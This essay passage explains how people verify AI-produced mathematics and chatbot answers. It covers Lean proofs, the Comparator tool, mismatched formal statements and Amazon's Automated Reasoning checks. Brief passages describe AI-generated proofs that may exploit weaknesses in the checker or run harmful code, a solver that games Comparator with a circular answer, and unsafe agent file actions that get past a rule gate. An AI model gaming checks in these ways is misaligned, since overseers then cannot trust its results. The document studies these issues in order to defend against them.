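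Förster and colleagues have not tested their visual proofs with users. The 2024 paper lists as open problems whether visual proofs work for large graphs, what contributes to perceptual complexity, whether response times depend on it, and when people accept a drawing as unimpeachable. The journal version repeats these questions and calls user studies the most important remaining work. It adds that people may be unable to manage even a number of observations that grows linearly with the size of the graph, which would rule out the drawing used to prove connectedness for all but small graphs.

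The journal version reports a small trial with ChatGPT as the judge. Good certificates seemed to help it reach the right answer, but it was generally very confident, and for the spanning tree and the round tour it relied on rough substitutes for the question. It also didn't always object to drawings that could conceal something, such as the one with the switch between the two clumps. It is therefore doubtful that a chatbot can stand in for a human judge, and even more doubtful that it can stand in for the defence lawyer.

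An earlier experiment supports one part of the framework. In *The Effect of Graph Layout on the Perception of Graph Properties*, Kypridemou, Zito and Bertamini (2020) tested 24 first-year psychology students who knew nothing about graphs. After an explanation and some practice, the students saw pairs of 16-vertex graphs for three seconds and had to say which was connected. They did no better than chance with a circular layout, and did best with a force-directed layout, which separated the two halves of a disconnected graph.

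This confirms that the layout can affect whether an untrained person sees a property. It also shows that a picture can help people see a property without proving it. The layout that helped the students most is the kind that the defence lawyer rejects in the money-laundering case, because one group might lie on top of another. Kypridemou and colleagues measured how often people were right after a quick look at drawings with nothing highlighted. A test of GraphTrials would have to give people as long as they liked, include some false certificates, and count how many of those they accepted.

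## Machine-checked proofs and the statement a person must still read

A drawing can prove only what a viewer can take in, and most mathematical arguments are far too long for that. With a proof assistant, people or AI systems write statements and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks every step mechanically. The reader doesn't have to read the proof, so its length doesn't matter. But the reader still has to understand what has been proved, and the program can't do that for them.

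Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its users share a library called Mathlib, which contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). People used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and ran to half a million lines. Autoformalization, in which an AI system translates ordinary language into a formal language, became practical in 2026. In March of that year, the company Math Inc. used it to produce a proof of similar length about packing spheres in 24 dimensions.

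### A proof in two lines

Here is the claim that 91 is not prime, written as a Lean theorem:

```
theorem composite_91 : ∃ a b : Nat, 1 < a ∧ 1 < b ∧ a * b = 91 :=
  ⟨7, 13, by decide⟩
```

The formal statement is the claim as written in the formal language. Here it runs from the first colon to the sign `:=`, and it means that there are natural numbers a and b, both greater than 1, whose product is 91. The second line is the proof. It supplies 7 and 13, the same certificate as before, and has Lean confirm the arithmetic by calculation. The name `composite_91` is only a label, and an author could give the same name to a theorem about something else. An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted*, an introduction for programmers, shows this with the theorem 2 = 2.

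The command `decide` runs a small program that looks for a proof. Lean has many such programs, called tactics, and some are large and complicated. A bug in a tactic does little harm, because Lean writes out the tactic's result as a complete proof and passes it to the kernel, the small core of the proof assistant that checks every step against the rules of the logic. If the second line gave 7 and 12, Lean would report an error.

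Lean's logic is a form of type theory, so this check resembles one that many programming languages perform. In those languages every piece of data has a type, such as number or text, and the compiler rejects a program that passes text to a function that takes a number. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of it is a piece of data of that type. A proof of a statement that begins "for every n" is a function that takes any n and returns a proof for that n. The kernel only has to confirm that the types match.

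In *Lean*, the notes of an MIT lecture, Subramanian (2026) presents this as a certificate scheme in which a small trusted kernel checks untrusted proofs. The scheme fits the definition of a certifying algorithm well. The proof is the witness, and an accepted witness guarantees the result because the rules of the logic never lead from truths to a falsehood. For mathematicians who trust set theory instead, Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that shows how to translate between set theory and a logic like Lean's. Translating back into set theory requires some extra assumptions about very large infinite sets.

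Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can check, cannot prove some true statements about numbers. A proof checker for such a system therefore cannot confirm every true statement, and when it rejects a proof, this means only that this particular proof failed.

### Pollack's two questions

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) imagined someone announcing a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and asked how anyone else could treat it as evidence. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pollack separated the question of whether the supposed proof follows the rules of its stated formal system from the question of whether the statement it proves is Fermat's Last Theorem.

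Independent checking answers the question about the rules, because anyone who doubts the announcement can run their own checker on the same proof. Pollack hoped this would make a formal proof no harder to believe, philosophically, than a proof in a journal. He admitted that the attempt did not wholly succeed, because machine checking relies on facts about the physical world, such as how computers behave, and informal mathematics does not. This difference seems smaller than Pollack made it, since a human referee can also fail.

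In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced such a proof, written in Lean by its model Claude. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* says the work took about eleven days and left no step unproved. People wrote only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the goal. The proof completed a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges for proof assistants, according to *FLT* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog. Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had been formalizing a different proof of the theorem.

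At 13 million lines, the proof is more than five times as long as Mathlib, so nobody is going to read it. Checking it by computer is also difficult. Buzzard describes in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) how Anthropic asked him to look at the code and his computer ran out of memory while compiling it, a step that includes checking the proofs. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. Anyone can in principle check a proof independently, but for one this large most people will have to rely on somebody with a bigger computer.

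On Pollack's other question, The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a comparison tool confirmed the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. A person still has to read that statement, but it is short, and many mathematicians have already read it.

### What the tick in the margin means

"Checked in Lean" can refer to checks of very different strength. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes four. The weakest is a pair of blue ticks beside a theorem in the editor. They mean that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. The ticks appear even if the theorem relies on a lemma whose proof is `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.

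The next check is a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Lean has three standard axioms, which mathematicians regard as harmless. An unfinished proof anywhere in the chain appears in the list as an extra axiom. So does the desired theorem itself, if an author has declared it as an axiom and then "proved" it in one step. A proof that hands a calculation to compiled code also adds an axiom to the list, because the reader must then trust Lean's compiler too.

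In a third check, a program called lean4checker sends the proofs that Lean has stored on disk back through the kernel. This catches code that adds a theorem to Lean's records without a proper check, but it doesn't protect against an author determined to deceive. Lean is a full programming language, and a Lean file can run arbitrary commands on the computer that compiles it, so a hostile file could delete the user's documents or tamper with the checking software. Buzzard therefore put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine, before trying to compile it.

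For that threat, the manual recommends a separate tool, Comparator, as the gold standard. The manual counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. An AI system can produce such a proof without intending any harm. If its training rewarded it whenever Lean accepted a proof, it may have learned to exploit any weakness that gets a proof accepted.

Even an honest project can compile without errors while its main theorem goes unchecked, because the build may leave out the file that contains it. The checklist in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* includes whether the build compiles that file.

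### What Comparator compares

To use Lean's *Comparator*, the person who wants to be convinced writes a short file, called the challenge, containing the formal statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. Whoever claims to have a proof supplies a second file, called the solution, with the same theorem and a full proof.

1. Comparator compiles both files in sandboxes and exports the results to a plain format, so that no code from the solution can interfere with the later steps.
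2. It confirms that the theorem in the solution has the same statement as the one in the challenge, and that every definition used in the statement is the same too.
3. It confirms that the proof uses no axioms except those on a list that the challenger has approved.
4. It runs the whole exported solution through the kernel afresh.

Comparing the definitions matters because the same words can express different claims. Suppose the challenge is to prove that 97 is composite, which is false. A solution could redefine multiplication so that any two numbers multiply to 97, then copy the challenge statement exactly. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, because the statement is true under that definition. Comparator would reject it because the solution defines the multiplication sign differently from the challenge.

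Someone relying on a proof that Comparator has accepted must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel, Comparator's own code, the sandbox, and the underlying operating system and hardware. The challenger must also not have compiled the solution earlier outside a sandbox, since it could have altered the challenge file. People have recently found soundness bugs in Lean, which could let it accept a false theorem. Comparator can therefore also check the proof with nanoda, a separate kernel, so that a false theorem would pass only if both kernels accepted it.

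The last trusted part is the challenge file. If the challenger makes a mistake in the statement, Comparator will still confirm a proof of the mistaken version.

Some questions also leave part of the statement for the solver to fill in. A challenger who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true may ask the solver for the answer and a proof that the conjecture is equivalent to it. Comparator's documentation shows that the solver can cheat by defining "the answer" as the conjecture itself, then proving that the conjecture is equivalent to itself. This proof passes every check but doesn't tell the challenger whether the conjecture is true. Comparator's developers therefore tell users to have a person or another program examine every such answer.

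### Valid proofs of the wrong claim

Removing the conditions `1 < a` and `1 < b` from the theorem about 91 leaves only the claim that 91 is the product of two natural numbers. That is true, since 1 × 91 = 91, but it is also true of every prime. The kernel would accept the proof, and a reader who looked only at the theorem's name would think it showed that 91 is composite.

In Xena, Buzzard gives an example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. This is false because natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well-formed.

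If the kernel is sound, nobody can prove a statement that is accidentally false, so people usually notice this sort of mistake. (However, an AI system asked to prove or disprove the claim could return a valid disproof, and a careless reader might think that Fermat was wrong.) Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous because the proof still passes the check. Leaving out a condition can do this, and so can adding an assumption that nothing satisfies, which makes the theorem true because it applies to no cases.

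### Problems that Erdős left unclear

One protection is to have someone other than the solver write the formal statement, preferably before a solution exists. The website erdosproblems.com collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By late 2025 it listed over 1,100, of which about 240 had formal statements in Lean and 17 had formal solutions, according to *Formalization of Erdős problems*. An AI system can work on one of these problems without any say in how the formal statement is worded, although whoever writes the statement still has to decide what Erdős meant.

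Problem 124 is about whether every sufficiently large number can be written as a sum of powers of several given bases, for instance 3, 4 and 7, with each power used at most once. The difficulty depends on whether the sums may include 1, the zeroth power of every base. If they may, the proof is short for suitable bases such as these. For any power M in the list, the smaller powers add up to at least M − 1, so the sums leave no gaps. Without the 1s the question is much harder, and for some bases the answer is no, because powers of even numbers can't add up to an odd number. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the version with the 1s in Lean. The proof was valid, but it left doubts about whether Erdős had meant to ask that version or the harder one.

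The outcome of Problem 741 depended on how "density" was read. The word roughly means the share of all whole numbers that belong to a set, but that share may never settle. Numbers that begin with the digit 1, for example, make up about 11 per cent of the numbers up to 999,999 and about 56 per cent of those up to 1,999,999, and the share keeps swinging between these levels. One standard definition leaves this set without a density, while another, called upper density, takes the highest level to which the share keeps returning. Anyone who writes a formal statement has to choose a definition, even if the ordinary wording leaves the choice open.

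A formal statement can also assume a major theorem that the proof checker has not verified. In May 2026 ChatGPT disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof used a deep theorem of number theory from the 1960s. Within a week, the company Logical Intelligence formalized the AI-written paper in Lean. As Buzzard explains in Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026), the formal statement was that if the number-theory theorem holds, then the conjecture is false. Lean had not checked the proof of that theorem, which takes more than 100 pages.

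This was a reasonable division of labour, since mathematicians already accepted the theorem. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a 1.2-million-line version without that assumption, which the company's model Sol had written in three weeks. The description "checked in Lean" would have been true of either disproof, so a reader would have had to look at the formal statement to know which part of the argument Lean had checked.

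### How much there is to read

The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is relatively easy to check because it takes one line and uses only notions that Mathlib already defines. Experts check Mathlib's definitions carefully, so a reader can usually rely on them. When a statement needs notions that Mathlib lacks, somebody has to define them, and a reader must also read those definitions to understand the theorem.

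This can take a lot of work. In November 2026, Xena described a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Those lines served only to state the conjecture and included no proof of it.

The same post discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the classification lists them all, including 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions that matter, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

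Buzzard considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. It is good evidence against many possible mistakes. If the code defined one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof. But the proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list stays true if the list also contains things that don't belong there.

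### Five minutes, and what they required

Someone with the right expertise can read a statement very quickly. In July 2026 Sol found a counterexample to a 60-year-old question of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck. A correspondent sent Buzzard a 12-page account of it. Buzzard replied that he would not read AI-written mathematics in prose and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later he received one written by Anthropic's model Fable. As Buzzard tells it in Xena, he scanned the 1,076 lines to check that they contained only theorems and nothing that would delete his files. Then, in under five minutes, he confirmed that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted the existence of the counterexample, and that the proof compiled. He then knew the answer was right without having followed the argument.

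A patient non-expert could have repeated part of this. Compiling the file takes a few commands, and Comparator can do the rest of the mechanical work once somebody has supplied a trustworthy statement. But the counterexample is a "group scheme of order 4" that is "not killed by 4". To see that this answers Grothendieck's question, a reader has to know the question and understand those terms. The reader also has to be able to read Lean and know that Mathlib's definition of a Hopf algebra, on which the statement rests, is the usual one. Buzzard needed only five minutes because he is a maintainer of Mathlib, had used Lean for about nine years, and had once spent a week working on this problem.

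Mathematicians who formalize their own results are well placed to check the formal statements, since they know what their theorems should say. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to have their papers verified. The AI system writes the proof, and the author can concentrate on whether the formal statement matches the theorem in the paper.

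Other readers would do better to find a qualified person who has read the formal statement and is willing to say publicly what it means. One careful reading can serve everybody who relies on the theorem, and it is far less work than refereeing the proof. Asking a chatbot to put the statement into plain English would mean trusting a chatbot's explanation again.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published the 722 manuscripts mentioned earlier, in which an internal model reported progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (a plus swapped with a minus). According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch also reports that OpenAI revised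 14 other manuscripts, and that the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suspected that more errors would turn up.

About 45 per cent of the 722 manuscripts came with some Lean code. Buzzard notes in Xena that the three withdrawn manuscripts had none. Lean would very probably have caught the mistake, because the argument breaks when a sign changes, so it contains a step that doesn't follow, and the kernel rejects such steps. But three withdrawals within a day are too few to show how much more reliable the manuscripts with Lean code are.

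Having "some Lean code" also doesn't mean that a paper's main theorem has been checked. Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the release that come with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One example is a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture, though Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive result in itself. OpenAI never said that the Lean files covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some of the files were still incomplete.

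For these 38 theorems, Lean had not confirmed the headline result, though someone who successfully ran the Lean proof supplied with a manuscript could easily have concluded that it had. Rechecking the proof with the kernel would not have revealed the mistake. Finding it takes a reader who can compare the formal statement with the paper. In mid-November, five weeks after the release, nobody had yet done this systematically for many of the manuscripts, though Buzzard had no reason to expect that they would fail the comparison.

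### Software that comes with a proof

People can also use Lean to prove theorems about programs, and sometimes an ordinary user would care about the statement proved and could understand it. In *Lean*, a talk at the University of Washington, de Moura (2026) gives the example of zlib, a data compression library. A general-purpose AI system translated zlib from the programming language C into Lean and made sure that the result passed the test suite. It then proved that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte (about 1.07 billion bytes), at any compression level, and then decompressing the result gives back the original data.

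A reader can see why that matters without knowing how compression works. The formal statement is three lines long, and a programmer who has never used Lean could probably guess most of its meaning. It also covers every input up to the size limit, which testing could not do.

Understanding what the theorem leaves out is harder. It doesn't guarantee that the compressed data is smaller than the original. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy a theorem of the same form. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that other programs can open the compressed files or that the software is fast, and it doesn't specify what the software does with a damaged file. The test suite may check some of these properties, but only in particular cases. To notice an omission, a user has to think of the missing property, and people who don't write software may not know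 which properties to ask for.

A reader also needs to know which program the theorem describes. Definitions determine what the theorem's terms mean, and here "compress" and "decompress" refer to the Lean code, so the proof covers only that code. It guarantees nothing about the C library that the AI system translated, even if the two behave identically in every test.

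## Turning everyday claims into rules a program can check

Unlike a program such as zlib, most of what people ask chatbots about has no exact meaning. A customer who wants to know whether a shop owes them a refund has a policy written in ordinary English and a chatbot's interpretation of it. To check that interpretation by logic, someone has to translate the policy into formal rules and the chatbot's answer into a formal claim. A program called a solver can then check whether the claim follows from the rules. AI systems can now do both translations, which extends autoformalization from theorems to refund policies and traffic law.

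### A refund policy with two conditions

Suppose a shop refunds every item returned unopened within 30 days, and no others. The formal version needs three variables: *days*, the number of days between delivery and return, and *opened* and *refund*, which are each true or false. The rule is that *refund* is true exactly when *days* is at most 30 and *opened* is false.

A chatbot tells a customer, "You are returning the blender after 10 days, so you will get a refund." In formal terms, the premise is that *days* equals 10, and the conclusion is that *refund* is true. The solver searches for a case that satisfies the policy and the premise but makes the conclusion false, and finds one in which the customer has opened the box. It also finds a case in which the box is still sealed and the conclusion is true. The claim is therefore undetermined, because it is compatible with the policy but doesn't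 follow from it.

If the customer had said the box was sealed, the solver would find no counterexample, so the claim would follow. If the customer were returning the blender after 45 days, the conclusion would be false in every case, so the claim would conflict with the policy. A counterexample is a certificate that most customers can check themselves by rereading the policy and seeing that an opened blender gets no refund.

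Suppose the AI system that translated the policy wrote two rules instead of one: if *days* is at most 30, *refund* is true; and if *opened* is false, *refund* is true. Each looks like a piece of the original sentence, but together they make either condition sufficient. If a customer opens the blender and returns it after 10 days, the solver will approve a chatbot's promise of a refund. The solver has applied the rules correctly, but the promise is wrong because the rules are more generous than the shop's policy. Similarly, a valid Lean proof can prove the wrong statement.

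A mistake in translating the answer can have the same effect. If the translation adds that the box is sealed, which the customer never said, the chatbot's original answer passes even under the correct rule.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing company, sells a service of this kind to businesses whose chatbots answer questions about their policies. An, Bayless and colleagues describe how it works in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model splits a policy document into passages and translates each into variables and rules. The service then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

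When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and conclusions. The solver compares the translations, and by default the service gives a verdict only if all three agree in meaning. The main verdicts are:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and the premises |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts them |
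| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false |
| Impossible | The premises themselves contradict the rules |

An and colleagues illustrate the service with an invented policy on park tickets. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and a chatbot says no. The basic price is $37.50. With the 40 per cent discount for seniors, a $10 fee for using a discount and 10 per cent tax, the total is $35.75. But the policy also lets visitors buy credits worth a dollar for 60 cents each, although using them limits the discount to 25 per cent. With 15 credits, the visit costs $35.34, so the senior has enough.

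Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct. The solver found the case with the credits and returned "Satisfiable", with figures for one case in which the visitor gets in and one in which the visitor doesn't. A reader can check the figures with a calculator. The verdict is less helpful than it could be, because the solver treats whether the visitor buys credits as an unknown fact. The visitor can decide to buy them, so the useful answer is yes.

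### What the 99 per cent counts

In 2025, AWS advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. AWS repeated the 99 per cent figure in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*.

In the main test by An and colleagues, the result above 99 per cent is for something they call soundness, which is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. They used 563 pairs of questions and answers about 59 documents. In 377 pairs the answer was correct. They made most of the others by removing, negating or combining the conditions in correct answers. The service judged each pair three times, using rules that no person had reviewed, and wrongly approved an answer 10 times. The same results look very different depending on what one counts:

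| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong approvals among all decisions | 10 of 1,689 (0.6%) |
| Wrong answers that the service approved | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Approvals that were wrong | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| Correct answers that the service approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| Decisions that were right, approvals and refusals together | 717 of 1,689 (42.4%) |

A checker that never approved anything would have a soundness of 100 per cent by this definition. The 1.8 per cent figure is closer to what soundness means for certificates, which is how often a false claim gets through. Ordinary accuracy was 42.4 per cent.

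An and colleagues measured how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval, because businesses wanted to know this. A customer looking at an approved answer needs to know what share of approvals are wrong, which was about one in 18 in the test. That share also depends on how often the chatbot makes mistakes. If half of the test answers had been correct instead of two-thirds, the same error rates in checking would have made about one approval in nine wrong.

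Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to judge the answers directly and given time to reason, approved 55 per cent of the correct ones, and 7.3 per cent of the answers it approved were wrong. Amazon's approvals were only a little more reliable, and much rarer. Because Amazon's service approved so few answers, it let through 10 wrong ones, compared with Sonnet's 49. The service may suit a bank that can pass every unapproved answer to its staff, but it is less useful to someone who has only the chatbot.

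Much of the service's caution comes from requiring three translations to match. With a single translation, the service approved 28 per cent of the correct answers but made 27 wrong approvals. Requiring a match can't catch an error in the policy rules, though, because all three translations use the same rules.

The chatbot can also use the solver's feedback to revise an answer. In the blender example, it could add "provided you have not opened the box". Three rounds of revision raised the share of answers rated "Valid" from 9 to 46 per cent on policies from six businesses. Letting a chatbot try again until it passes might also lead it to an answer that the checker wrongly approves. An and colleagues have some evidence from 14 questions that the documents could not answer. After up to ten revisions, Amazon's service had approved an answer to one question, while a single language model acting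 as judge had approved answers to all 14.

They acknowledge that the errors they inserted may not resemble those chatbots make in practice. A wrong answer made by deleting a condition may be easier or harder to catch than one where a chatbot got the customer's situation wrong.

### Who reviews the rules

The business has to review the rules, ideally with people who know the policy. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* tells customers to read the extracted rules and a report that links each rule to passages in the source document, then to write test questions. Experts can inspect the rules in a logical language, and others can read them in structured English. A program produces this English by filling in fixed templates such as "if … then …", so no language model can add anything.

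An and colleagues tried such a review on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair. The policy begins by stating that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and lists exceptions much later. The AI translation turned the opening statement into a rule without exceptions. When a chatbot correctly said that a passenger who had been denied boarding could get a refund, the service returned "Impossible" and displayed the two conflicting rules, which helped the reviewers find the mistake.

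They also had to settle questions the policy left open, because a solver can't determine what the airline meant. The policy offers a refund if departure is at least five hours late, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can claim one.

The review took several person-hours. In a test of 62 items, 2 of the service's 13 approvals were wrong before the review. Afterwards, all 20 approvals were right, but the service still failed to approve 24 of the 44 correct answers. The reviewers used some of the test items during the review and set about a third aside, so the improvement may be smaller on new questions.

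AWS has since automated part of this work. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes tools that work out how to change the rules so that they pass tests an AWS customer has written in ordinary language. This saves effort but makes the choice of tests more important. The faulty blender rules would pass every test about a sealed blender returned within 30 days. A test about a shopper who should be refused, such as one who opened the blender and returns it after 10 days, would reveal the mistake.

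Even a perfect set of rules covers only the facts it has variables for. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." The service might rate this "Valid" if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine.

*interwhen* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a small checking program for each rule in a policy. This suits a precise rule, such as a shop's rule that refunds for cancelled orders go only to the original means of payment. Rules such as "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" are much harder to encode, because someone first has to decide what would count as breaking them.

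Ambiguity also makes translation systems hard to test. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that translates sentences such as "the light must turn red before the gate opens" into a logic for the order of events. The paper removed 48.43 per cent of the data in existing test sets as ambiguous or inconsistent. On the two strictest of the remaining sets, the system translated 96.4 and 100 per cent correctly. Those scores don't cover the removed sentences, but a business would still have to deal with any similar ones in its refund policy.

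### Meeting a specification and being true

A shop's policy can establish its refund rule, but not whether a particular box is sealed. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, distinguishes two kinds of verification on this basis. Semantic verification would show that an output is true of the world, such as that a diagnosis is correct. Computational verification shows that an output meets a stated specification, given certain inputs. Koomullil attempts only computational verification, on the grounds that semantic verification would require a formal description of the world.

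In an invented medical case, a chatbot recommends a drug and says the patient's kidney function is within the permitted range, but the drug's label contradicts this. One AI model splits the recommendation into separate claims, and another rates how strongly the available documents support or contradict each claim. An ordinary program adds up the weight of the contradicted claims and withholds the recommendation if the total exceeds a limit. Lean checks that the program added the weights and applied the limit correctly, but it can't check whether the AI model identified the contradiction correctly.

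Koomullil's certificates declare such dependencies as named axioms, so they appear when someone asks Lean what a theorem relies on. The assumptions fall into four groups:

- Lean's three standard axioms.
- Established mathematical theorems that the code assumes without proof for now.
- Cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can find two files with the same digital fingerprint.
- Judgements by AI models or people.

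Koomullil expects that formal libraries will eventually remove the need for the mathematical and cryptographic assumptions. For cryptography this seems optimistic, because nobody has proved that finding two such files is infeasible. Either way, the system will still depend on five judgements, including that the AI model split the answer into claims faithfully and that it rated support and contradiction correctly. For each judgement, Koomullil lists the evidence an operator should hold and, for most, how often to repeat the tests. A regulator who can't assess the code could still ask for that evidence.

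Koomullil tested the contradiction check on answers to questions that require facts from several passages. It caught all 264 answers into which an AI model had inserted a contradiction, and wrongly blocked 6.4 per cent of 203 unaltered answers. At the stricter setting originally planned, it wrongly blocked 22.7 per cent. A much simpler check that only looked for contradictions caught 97.7 per cent and wrongly blocked 4.4 per cent, so the more elaborate check added little in this test.

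Another reason for caution is that Koomullil rewrote three of the six hypotheses after earlier runs. The test also favoured contradictions that GPT-5 could recognize, because GPT-5 did the rating in the system under test and was on the panel of three AI models that had screened the altered answers. The panel discarded those that most of its members did not consider contradictory.

Another pilot concerned document search, which often works by turning texts into lists of numbers and comparing them. The certificate records whether harmless rewordings of a text change its numbers less than changes of meaning do. The pilot used two programs to produce the numbers. For short questions, the condition held in 30 per cent of cases with one program and 20 per cent with the other. For long paragraphs, it held in all 64 cases with one and in 63 with the other. The certificate is accurate either way,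 but for short questions it will usually show that the condition fails.

The last pilot shows most clearly what a specification can miss. Koomullil wrote rules for an AI agent that managed files, and inserted 18 unsafe actions into its work. A gate with Lean-checked rules blocked 12, short of the 95 per cent target, while a simple list of forbidden commands blocked 5. Five of the six actions that got through were deletions within the rules' limit on how many were allowed, and the sixth moved a recent file, which no rule forbade. Every action that passed met the written rules, so the proof was sound but the rules were incomplete.

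### From certificate back to plain English

Even when a certificate proves the right thing, the person who has to act on it may be unable to read it. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) deals with certificates about compliance procedures in finance. One certificate proves that a procedure can get from "RegulatoryReporting" to "RegulatoryCheck" by listing the seven states it can pass through on the way.

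Their method, cycle consistency, translates the certificate into English and back:

1. A small neural network turns the certificate into a sentence or two, copying the names of the states directly so that it can't misspell them.
2. Another network sees only this text and rebuilds the certificate from it.
3. An ordinary program compares the rebuilt certificate with the original.

The explanation passes if every fact in the rebuilt certificate is also in the original. It can omit some facts and still pass, since a reader may not need every step of a long path.

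On 420 test certificates, 90.0 per cent of the explanations passed. Rodriguez and colleagues also prompted four general-purpose models to do both translations, in all 16 pairings. The best result was 76.1 per cent, with Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles. But their own system could generate up to 37 versions of an explanation and choose one by how much of the certificate the other network recovered, which the prompted models could not do. This selection accounts for the advantage, since the trained networks reached only 61.7 per cent with a single fixed setting. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the prompted models could use the same selection, but estimate that it would take them about 370 seconds per certificate, compared with less than a fifth of a second for the trained networks.

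The domain is also narrow. The networks' vocabulary covers 207 state names and about 330 common English words, and they were trained on 48 sentence templates. The pass rate fell to 82.4 per cent when the test explanations followed templates that were not in the training data. The networks would need new training for a new domain.

Since the comparison can run on every explanation, a bank could withhold those that fail. A pass shows that a network trained on this kind of text could recover the certificate, but Rodriguez and colleagues ran no formal test with human readers. They report only that the people in charge of the procedures found the explanations comprehensible and suitable for compliance reports.

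Their sample explanations give some reason for doubt. One begins, "Property 'the property' is safe up to depth 11." A compliance officer can't tell from this which requirement the procedure meets. The comparison covers only the states, their roles and a few numbers, so it can't detect that the property is missing.

### When AI makes both translations

Translating the rules back into English helps non-experts mainly by letting them compare two pieces of English. The faulty blender rules become "You get a refund if you return the item within 30 days" and "You get a refund if you have not opened the item." Most customers would notice, without reading any logic, that these don't match the shop's policy. But the translation back has to be accurate, and a language model might hide the mistake by translating the faulty rules into a more sensible policy. Fixed templates, like those Amazon uses, can't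 do that, although hundreds of templated rules are tedious to read.

Programs can also do the comparison. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a statement into logic, back into English and into logic again, then check whether the two logical versions are equivalent. They tried this on the Texas Transportation Code and the Texas Parks and Wildlife Code. Disagreement shows that at least one step went wrong, and their system tries to find and repair it. Agreement is weaker evidence, because if the first translation of the blender policy is wrong and every later step is accurate, the two versions still agree. Catching that error requires a comparison with the original policy.

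AI-written explanations can also lose details that matter. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, studied policies that determine who can open which files in a cloud service. They had language models explain 587 policies in English, rebuild each policy from the explanation alone, and then explain the rebuilt version. With models trained to reason, the two explanations were 91 to 96 per cent similar on an automatic measure. Yet the share of rebuilt policies that allowed exactly the same requests as the originals ranged from 36 to 94 per cent, depending on the model. Someone comparing only the explanations could therefore miss that a rebuilt policy gives access to the wrong files.

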